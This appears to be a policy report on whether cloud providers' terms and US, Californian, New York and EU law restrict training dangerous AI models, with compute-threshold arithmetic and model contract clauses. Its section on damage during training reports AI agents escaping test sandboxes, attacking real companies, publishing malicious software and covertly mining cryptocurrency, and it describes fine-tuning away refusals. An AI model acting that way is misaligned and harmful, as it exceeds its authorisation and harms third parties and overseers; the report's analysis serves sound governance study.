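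Companies that proceed without a required licence risk civil or criminal penalties. Even if a foreign company has not broken the regulations, BIS can put it on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American goods. For a foreign provider such as Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam and rents out American GPUs, being listed would probably be worse than a fine. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that the May 2025 documents are guidance, not regulations, but raise the standard of due diligence BIS expects. The catch-all controls they are based on are binding law.

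The largest omission is domestic customers. The statement doesn't cover an American company training a model for itself, however dangerous the model is. A company that meant to build a biological weapon would be committing a crime under other laws, but one without that intent wouldn't need anyone's permission to train a model that made such weapons easier to build. The statement also doesn't cover customers from Britain or India, although other export rules on weapons still apply to them.

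The statement also leaves out honest Chinese customers. Suppose Customer B, which fine-tunes a model on data about how viruses spread, were a vaccine company based in Shanghai. Its provider might know all about the data and still have no reason to think B would use the model for a weapon. The statement therefore restricts use, but takes effect at the training stage. It stops a provider from knowingly helping a Chinese weapons programme train a model, but it doesn't deal with models that become dangerous in other people's hands.

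Even the list of countries has little to do with AI. Cambodia left Group D:5 in February 2026 after the State Department took it off the list of embargoed countries, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The statement then no longer covered Cambodian companies' training runs, regardless of what their models could do.

### A cap on computing for Chinese companies

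For years BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy advanced GPUs could therefore rent them in a third country. The Biden administration tried to restrict this in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered exports of some models' parameters. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

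On 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its earlier policy with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (group D:5), or to such a company's foreign subsidiaries. BIS says it wants to stop these companies from using American chips to train advanced AI models. It calls these "Super Intelligence" models, the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "AI".

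The provider's knowledge of what the model is for no longer matters, which brings the rule much closer to a training restriction than the May 2025 statement. It limits the quantity of computing instead. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a GPU that many developers have used for training, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them. With 16-bit numbers, the speed is

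12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.

A training program might achieve 40% of that in practice, about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that rate, a customer would need about 230 days to pretrain the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore seriously hinders pretraining a frontier model, but it would not hinder a customer like Customer B in Shanghai, whose whole fine-tuning run would take a little over three minutes on such a fleet.

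BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, so the rule should not cover the harmless film model from the earlier example. But to apply the exemption, someone has to establish what the customer is running.

The rule requires cloud providers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Providers with several sites must add up the computing across "linked" data centres, those that work together as a unified whole. If a data centre starts exceeding the threshold after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator may need a licence for the change of use. If a data centre already exceeded the threshold, its owner or operator has 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the training outright.

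The rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and BIS says the targets are overseas data centres. It does not seem to cover GPUs that a Chinese company rents inside the United States, so an American data centre could apparently provide what one in Singapore could not, unless the provider knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. Some details may still change, because the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

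### Identifying customers and reporting their training

The customer-identification rule that the trade associations opposed in 2024 would have covered American data centres. It began with Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers to hide. Commerce asked for comments that September. In October 2023, Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 added AI training, and on 29 January 2024 Commerce published a proposed rule that combined the two, as the law firm Akin recounts in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

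American providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners before opening an account, and to collect names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses from which customers logged in. The duty to report foreign customers' training would also have applied when an arrangement changed later, for instance if a customer rented machines to host a website and then began training on them. The Commerce Department could have audited providers and sought penalties for violations, but reporting a training run would not in itself have stopped it.

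*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes a small fine-tuning run. Commerce planned to set the technical conditions for a reportable model in later interpretive rules. The reporting duty depended on whether a model could assist cyber activity, although the definition Commerce borrowed from Executive Order 14110 also mentions biological weapons and models that evade human control. A foreign customer with a virology model might therefore not have triggered it. The rule did not apply to an account once the provider had verified that the customer and its owners were all US persons.

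Executive Order 14110 went further for American developers, requiring them to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower. This is one of the few attempts in US policy to adjust a computing threshold for danger, but Customer B's fine-tuning run would still be about 1,700 times below that threshold. Companies also had to report any very large computing clusters they owned. The order did not forbid any training.

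Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the main legal basis for the part of the proposed rule about training. The part about identifying customers could still rest on an order Trump issued in 2021. AGORA still listed the whole rule as proposed in March 2025, and Commerce appears never to have finalised it.

Congress has meanwhile considered giving Commerce broader powers. The *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce control "remote access" under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports and transfers. It covers access by a foreign person, through a cloud service or another network connection, if Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the bill as prohibiting such access without a licence, but under the bill's text, Commerce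 would have to write regulations before anyone needed one.

Those regulations could cover GPUs inside the United States, because the definition depends on the foreign user's location rather than the chips'. The definition also includes negligent access, so Commerce might be able to set a lower standard than the "knowledge" required in its May 2025 statement. The definition would still not cover American customers.

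The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the bill tracker The Lobby. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to another tracker, PolicySoup. If the Senate does not act on the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Two members of the House introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would allow cloud providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. This could help address SIIA's objection based on the Stored Communications Act. But a provider can report only what it notices, and the bill's sponsors are concerned with foreign adversaries.

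### California's vetoed rules for computing clusters

California came closest to giving cloud providers a general role in overseeing training when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million, and separately covered large fine-tuning runs on those models.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol. These were conditions on training, like the invented clause that requires a testing plan for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that started training on AWS without meeting them would have broken AWS's AUP by using AWS for an illegal activity. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass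 casualties from a biological weapon.

Operators of large computing clusters also had to act whenever a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. They had to record the customer's identity, how it paid and its business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. If the customer came back for another large run, they had to check again. They had to keep records for the state's attorney general and be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models. These duties applied to American customers as well as foreign ones.

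The bill would have required operators to be able to shut machines down, which would have been hard to reconcile with a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI that gives CoreWeave few grounds for doing so. Operators would not have had to decide when a customer's model was too dangerous to continue, so a cloud provider would not have had to judge a rival's model. However, the bill did not specify who would order a shutdown.

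Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Customer B illustrates his point about smaller models well. But that point is a better argument for adding a second rule for dangerous biological data than for having no rule on the largest training runs.

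### Laws that leave training to the developer

A year later, Newsom signed a replacement, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but drops both the conditions on training and the duties for computing clusters. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from using models internally. All developers above the FLOP threshold must notify the state of critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new model.

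SB 53 could make a developer's own promises enforceable, though it doesn't itself prohibit training any model. If a developer pledged in its framework to stop training a model that reached a certain capability, but continued anyway, it would violate the law and arguably its cloud contract. The weakness is that the developer writes the pledge and can change it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

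New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but would have allowed them to train it. Hochul and the legislature agreed to bring the law closer to California's, and it now relies on published frameworks and on incident reports due within 72 hours. KPMG's *Regulatory Recap* (2026) for July lists Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act as signed into law.

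The EU AI Act, the law that AWS names, requires more. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it trained the model, including how much computation it used. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

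The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Notice can be due before training ends, since developers plan large runs in advance, but the developer does not need the Commission's approval for the run. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Those powers concern the EU market, so they would be of limited use against a company that trained a dangerous model and never offered it there.

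A voluntary code of practice under the Act goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed as developers of their own models, but the code does not require them to hold their cloud customers to the same commitment. Because the code is voluntary, AWS could treat a customer's departure from it as illegal only if the departure also broke the Act.

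The EU rules mostly don't cover small fine-tuning runs. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Microsoft's framework uses the same fraction, so Customer B is as far below the EU threshold as it is below Microsoft's.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it forbid training? | Task for cloud providers |
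|---|---|---|---|
| BIS statement, May 2025 | Guidance on binding controls | Without a licence, if a D:5 or Macau party's model is for listed weapons or military intelligence | Watch for warning signs and seek a licence |
| BIS remote-access rule | In force since November 2026 | No, but it limits the computing available to D:5 and Macau companies | Check ownership and seek a licence above the threshold |
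| Customer-identification rule | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finalised | No | Identify foreign customers and report some training |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Not by itself | Depends on later regulations |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, unless safeguards are in place first | Identify customers, assess their plans, be able to shut down |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | None |
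| New York RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | No | None |

### Proposals for a power to block training

The federal government's newest arrangement for American developers applies to finished models. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government is running a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls can therefore reach an American developer, but in that case they did so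 only after the models existed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to act earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier developers and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic would find such rules easier to meet than a new competitor would, but that does not settle whether the government needs the power to block training.

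If Congress created this power, cloud providers could enforce it immediately through their contracts. A developer that continued a blocked run on Azure would breach Microsoft's ban on uses that a government order prohibits. CoreWeave would gain even more, because a binding order is one of the few grounds on which it can suspend OpenAI. The government would judge the danger, and CoreWeave would only have to switch off the machines. Customer B would probably be unaffected, because Amodei's proposal covers frontier developers and B is fine-tuning a model that anyone can download.

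## What the gap means for catastrophic risk

A contract rule on training would prevent a catastrophe only if the danger began on rented machines, the provider's existing rules applied too late to stop it, and nothing else would have stopped it. How often that would happen depends on how a dangerous model comes to do harm, and there are four main routes. Someone may steal a finished model, or its developer may publish it. A model may do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. A small group may adapt a published model for a biological attack or a cyberattack. Someone may also misuse a biological model that scientists built for good reasons. The evidence on these routes comes from experiments and from incidents with limited damage, so it is only indirect evidence about the risk of mass casualties.

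### Stolen and published models

The file that holds a trained model is easy to move. At 16 bits per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 200 gigabytes. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit connection in under half an hour.

Use restrictions do little against theft because the developer who accepted them is the victim. The thief may have no account with the provider and can run the model anywhere. Microsoft's ban on extracting model weights doesn't appear to cover a model that a customer trained on a rented machine. A thief working from another Azure account would breach Microsoft's ban on unauthorised access, but suspending that account would not recover the model.

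Published models are just as hard to recall. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer generally undo this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the safeguard of leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which a developer can do only before or during pretraining.

Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered models, they removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, those containing at least two terms from a list drawn from texts on dual-use biology. They then attacked the finished models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by other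 methods, and did no worse on unrelated subjects. The test used multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to bioweapons but harmless in itself.

The protection looks weaker when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack takes about ten GPU-hours and costs roughly $50, if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with fine-tuning. Filtering would slow down an unskilled thief, but probably not a competent one.

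Security is the better safeguard against theft, and the developer needs it in place before the model exists. A training restriction could make that security a condition of starting a large run, as California's vetoed bill would have done. This could change a lot for a developer that has never published a safety framework, though it would change little for one that already takes security seriously. The provider could also check part of the security. Heim and colleagues count protecting models from theft among the main things compute providers can do for AI safety, although a provider can do less about a customer's disloyal employee.

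A provider could forbid customers to publish a dangerous model without restricting training at all. It could apply the rule in time if it knew what the model could do, but it usually wouldn't know unless it had required tests. AWS and Microsoft also sell access to open-weight models, so a strict rule might cover some of the models in their own catalogues.

### Damage during training and testing

A model can also do harm before it has any users. Developers now train models to act as agents that run programs and use other software on their own, and they test how well these agents can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text.

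On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorized shared message board.

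Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later, after a review of 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident. Each time, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It attacked that company in four runs, extracting credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but continued anyway. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort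 its task.

Anthropic is most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. Its September 2026 assessment is harsher, finding that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their task recklessly. Researchers reran the models from points in the original logs after changing the evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research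 model usually kept attacking in the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

These incidents fall some way short of the loss-of-control scenarios that worry people most. A tester had told each model to attack something, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had other goals or tried to hide what they did. Serious cases also seem rare, since a wider search of 481 million logs found no others as bad. But the behaviour has not gone away. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may be weak evidence of how they would behave on real networks.

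*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on an agent model called ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers where the team was training the model. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, then matched the alerts to times when the agent was running code. The agent had opened a hidden route to an outside machine and used some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do this, and its tasks didn't require it.

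If an agent did these things on rented machines, its developer would probably breach several existing terms.

| Provider | Breaking into an outside system | Publishing malicious software | Mining on the training GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Violates the security of a computer system | Falls under the same ban | Forbidden |
| Microsoft | Unauthorised access, including attempts | Distributing malware | Forbidden |
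| Google Cloud | Only as illegal activity or a violation of others' rights | Distributing destructive items | Forbidden without approval |
| CoreWeave | Unauthorised access, including scanning for weaknesses | Harmful software | Forbidden without permission |

A developer can violate a provider's terms without intending to, and CoreWeave, for example, can suspend a customer for doing so. When AWS judges a violation, it may consider what the customer did to prevent it, which would help a developer with good containment. Google Cloud's policy is less clear about unintentional violations. Its clause on unauthorised access protects only Google's own services, and computer-crime laws often require intent, so an accidental break-in elsewhere might not count as illegal activity.

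The use restrictions therefore apply as soon as the agent breaks in, but someone has to notice the break-in before anyone can enforce them. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the attacks, and Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident involving Opus 4.6. CoreWeave requires customers to report violations that they know about or reasonably should know about, but this requirement would not have produced a report while the attack was under way.

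A training restriction would not automatically work better. If it required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, it would lead to more tests like these, so it would also need to require containment. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But it had thought the tests were isolated, so another contractual promise would hardly have helped. An independent check of the network might have found the open connection.

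The ROME case suggests that a cloud provider can supply such a check. Monitoring traffic also has an advantage over reading a model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour.

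However, isolation is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

### Published models adapted for attacks

When a small group fine-tunes an open-weight model for an attack, the original developer has already created most of the model's ability to help. All five providers' bans on illegal use cover the attempt, but the providers would have trouble detecting it.

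Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much such a group could gain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on GPU time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and, separately, on hacking exercises.

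The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3, a closed model from OpenAI, on only one of the company's four biology tests, by a single point. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. It also scored below o3 on hacking tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

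OpenAI was assessing its own product, but its test was unusually demanding, since most developers had tested only the version they released. The result is reassuring about one model in 2025 but much less so about later ones. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that still holds, models as good at hacking as those in the 2026 incidents could be available to download within a year, or may be already. This is more worrying for cyberattacks than for biology, where the attacker still has to do difficult laboratory work.

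Wallace and colleagues' results are also evidence against relying on partial data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's pretraining, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount.

A limit based on computing power would miss nearly all such attackers. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100 GPU costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its maximum speed, so a million dollars buys about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than 1/300 of a 10²⁶ threshold, and ten million dollars would still buy only about 1/30 of it. A rule about the subject of the training could apply to these attackers, but it would add little to the provider's powers, because the provider is already allowed to cut off anyone preparing an attack.

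Checking who customers are would probably help more. A group that spent a million dollars would need about 350 GPUs for a month, which is enough for a provider to take some interest in the customer. But a group that only wanted to remove a model's refusals could do that on a few GPUs of its own.

### Biological models built for science

A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot's model learns from text. It can estimate how a mutation changes a protein, which is useful for designing vaccines but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Scientists typically publish such models. Because their purpose is lawful, no use restriction applies, and anyone who later misuses a copy may run it at home.

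The usual safeguard is to leave viruses out of the training data. The developers of ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins, and the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how durable this safeguard is. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They trained some models on the full data, some on data with no viral proteins, and some on data missing only a narrower group, such as proteins from viruses that infect humans.

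In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect, and researchers scored how well the rankings matched laboratory measurements on a scale from −1 to 1. Filtering lowered the largest model's average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left its score on other proteins almost unchanged. The loss grew with the size of the model, so filtering seems to become more effective as models improve. But most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and for some others there was almost none.

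The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had held back, and performance recovered almost completely. The most expensive recovery took between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and costs $47 to $79. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the data, though most of the data is public. The researchers trained each model only once, using one design. Their tests measure prediction, and nobody yet knows how to translate those results into an ability to cause harm.

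Pretraining is cheap too. By the earlier rule of thumb, the largest model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost roughly $19,000 at the same prices. That amount of compute is about one-eighteenth of the special threshold for biological models in Biden's revoked executive order. Maiwald and colleagues did not need a commercial cloud because they had time on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded British supercomputer.

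On this route, the customers are honest scientists who would mostly obey a training rule if there were one. The difficulty is deciding what the rule should require. Requiring them to filter their data would delay a capable attacker by a day and add $80 to the attacker's costs. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data that would make them dangerous.

They are more hopeful about controlling access to data. Their models needed sequences from a particular virus family to perform well on it, and learned little about it from other families. A control could also be narrow, because proteins from viruses that infect humans made up only 0.11% of the entries. Removing 42 times as many entries made the filter only about 1.6 times as effective in one of the larger models. But the institutions that run the sequence databases, not cloud providers, decide who can download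 them.

### Reasons to think the gap matters little

One argument against restricting training is that a model does nothing until somebody runs it, so the person to stop is whoever plans an attack. Even in the 2026 break-ins, a human had told the models to hack something. Criminal law and every provider's terms already forbid such attacks. On this view, restricting training holds developers responsible for what strangers might do with a model that most people would use for ordinary work.

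That argument is sound for a hosted model, but not for a stolen or published copy that someone runs elsewhere. The ROME agent is also a small counterexample, since it mined cryptocurrency without anyone telling it to.

A reckless developer could also avoid one provider's rule by renting from a less strict provider, moving to another country or buying its own chips. Heim and colleagues accept much of this and say their own oversight proposal depends on many countries adopting it.

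How easily a developer can leave a provider depends on how much computing it needs. Someone who needs 20 hours on one GPU can get it almost anywhere, so a provider's contract would do almost nothing to stop them. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips working together has only a few possible suppliers and may wait months for space. If the largest providers had similar rules, it would struggle to avoid them without its own data centres. Most of a rule's benefit might come from developers who are merely careless, because they would rather meet a reasonable condition than move a training run.

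Contracts seem to deter malicious customers even less than criminal law does. Someone willing to risk life in prison is unlikely to worry about losing an AWS account, so providers should not expect a training clause to deter terrorists. The clause would mainly help the provider, which would not have to prove intent. On three of the four routes, the customer who trains the model has no malicious intent anyway.

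The best-supported objection to a broad ban is that it would obstruct defensive and scientific work. Wallace and colleagues deliberately made a model better at dangerous tasks. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on text about biological threats, and Maiwald and colleagues restored the viral knowledge that a filter had removed. A ban on training for dangerous capabilities would have kept all three projects off rented machines, and developers would know much less about which safeguards work. CoreWeave's rule on security research already has this flaw, because defenders who follow it must wait for written consent, while attackers can ignore it. Vaccine designers also need the sequences that a biological rule would single out.

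Requiring approval would reduce this problem, but it would also cause delays and give the provider considerable discretion. A rule that applied only to very large runs would avoid the problem almost entirely, because all three projects fall far below 10²⁶ FLOP. But it would also miss everyone on the two routes that start with a small training run. No single threshold would exempt the scientists and still cover the people who would misuse the same methods.

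### Where a training rule would matter most

The missing rule probably matters most for very large models that someone steals or publishes. Their developers have few other providers to choose from and a business to protect, so they would usually comply, and conditions should be imposed before the model exists. But a provider with a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI would still have little power to enforce the rule. The gap probably matters second most for incidents during training and testing. The current terms forbid the conduct, but they don't require a developer to show beforehand that its agents can't reach the internet.

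It is harder to judge how much the gap matters for biological models. The gap in the terms is widest there, since an honest laboratory can train almost anything without breaching a clause, but closing it in cloud contracts alone would achieve little while the data is public and the training costs less than a car. A new clause would change almost nothing for a small group that fine-tunes a published model, because the provider is already allowed to cut the group off but doesn't know what the group is doing.

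## What a rule on training could say and how it could be checked

A cloud provider that wanted to restrict training could ban models with certain capabilities, or it could require customers to give notice of very large runs, do safety work before a run starts, or answer questions. These options differ mainly in how much the provider would have to find out for itself.

### Four model clauses

The most direct option is a capability ban:

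> Customer will not use the Services to train a model that could give a person without specialist training meaningful help in causing mass casualties.

This resembles the thresholds that Microsoft and Google DeepMind apply to their own models. But a customer can find out whether it has complied only by testing the model, and by then it may already have broken the rule. The ban would also give developers a reason not to test their models, since the provider would then have no results to use against them. Limiting the ban to models that the customer "knows or should know" are dangerous would help, though lawyers would then argue about which capabilities a developer should have foreseen.

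A notice clause avoids judging the model at all:

> Customer will notify Provider at least 30 days before starting a training run that it expects to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, counting all computing for the run, whoever supplies it.

The notice would give the provider a written statement of what the GPUs are for and a month to ask about it, without forbidding anything. The provider would usually already know about such a customer, because the customer has to reserve tens of thousands of GPUs. The contract would have to define a run, for instance whether it includes later fine-tuning, abandoned attempts, and the computing another model uses to generate the training data.

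A framework clause adds a condition:

> Before starting a run that requires notice, Customer will publish a safety framework that names the dangerous capabilities Customer will test for and the results that would make Customer stop. Customer will follow the framework, test the model during training and before any release, and confirm to Provider in writing that it has done so.

The provider would check only that the framework exists and that the confirmations arrive, so a developer could still write a weak framework. For developers that California's SB 53 already holds to their frameworks, the clause would mainly give the provider its own right to act if they break a commitment. It would change more for a developer whose revenue is below the law's threshold but who can still raise the money for a very large training run.

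The mildest option is a duty to answer questions:

> Customer will answer, within five working days, Provider's reasonable questions about any training run on the Services, including questions about its size, the general nature of the training data and the results of any safety tests. Customer need not hand over code, data or model parameters.

AWS's terms already include duties of this kind. The Service Terms have one for rented GPUs, and the Responsible AI Policy has one for AWS's AI services. The policy lets AWS ask about a customer's "intended uses" and compliance.

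Under the policy, AWS can learn what a customer says it is doing and can treat a refusal to answer as a breach, but it has no clear right to learn how dangerous the resulting model might be. A customer building a model with Nova Forge could truthfully reply that the model is for protein research, and that would satisfy the duty to answer. AWS could ask about test results only if they bore on compliance, and they mostly wouldn't, because the policy doesn't restrict what a new model can do. The policy also sets no deadline and doesn't require evidence.

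### What a compute threshold catches and misses

To see who would have to give notice, suppose that each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of the maximum speed of an Nvidia H100. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours,

or about 116 days on 25,000 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $139 million. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, and the same 25,000 GPUs would finish it in 28 hours.

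*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the training compute of several well-known models. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 come from their developers, and those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The costs below assume the same speed and price for every run, so they are not what the developers paid.

| Training run | FLOP | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Highest threshold it exceeds |
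|---|---|---|---|
| Customer B's fine-tuning on virus data | 6 × 10¹⁹ | $83 | None |
| Largest protein model in the filtering study described earlier | 5.7 × 10²¹ | $8,000 | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $4.6 million | 10²⁴ |
| The 100-billion-parameter example | 6 × 10²⁴ | $8.3 million | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $29 million | 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $53 million | 10²⁵ |
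| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $92 million | 10²⁵ |

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed all four of the real language models, including GPT-5, though the newest models from the leading developers may well exceed it. A provider that wanted to hear about models like those four would need a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁴. At 10²⁴, the clause would begin to affect start-ups and well-funded universities.

Lowering the compute threshold helps much less with biological models. The protein model is about 175 times too small to reach a threshold of 10²⁴, and Customer B's run is nearly 17,000 times too small. Even the threshold for biological models in Biden's revoked executive order, about $139,000 of computing at these prices, would have covered neither. A threshold low enough to include B would apply to anyone who spent $83 on training with such data. A threshold that low would serve no purpose, and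 the provider might as well write a rule about the data.

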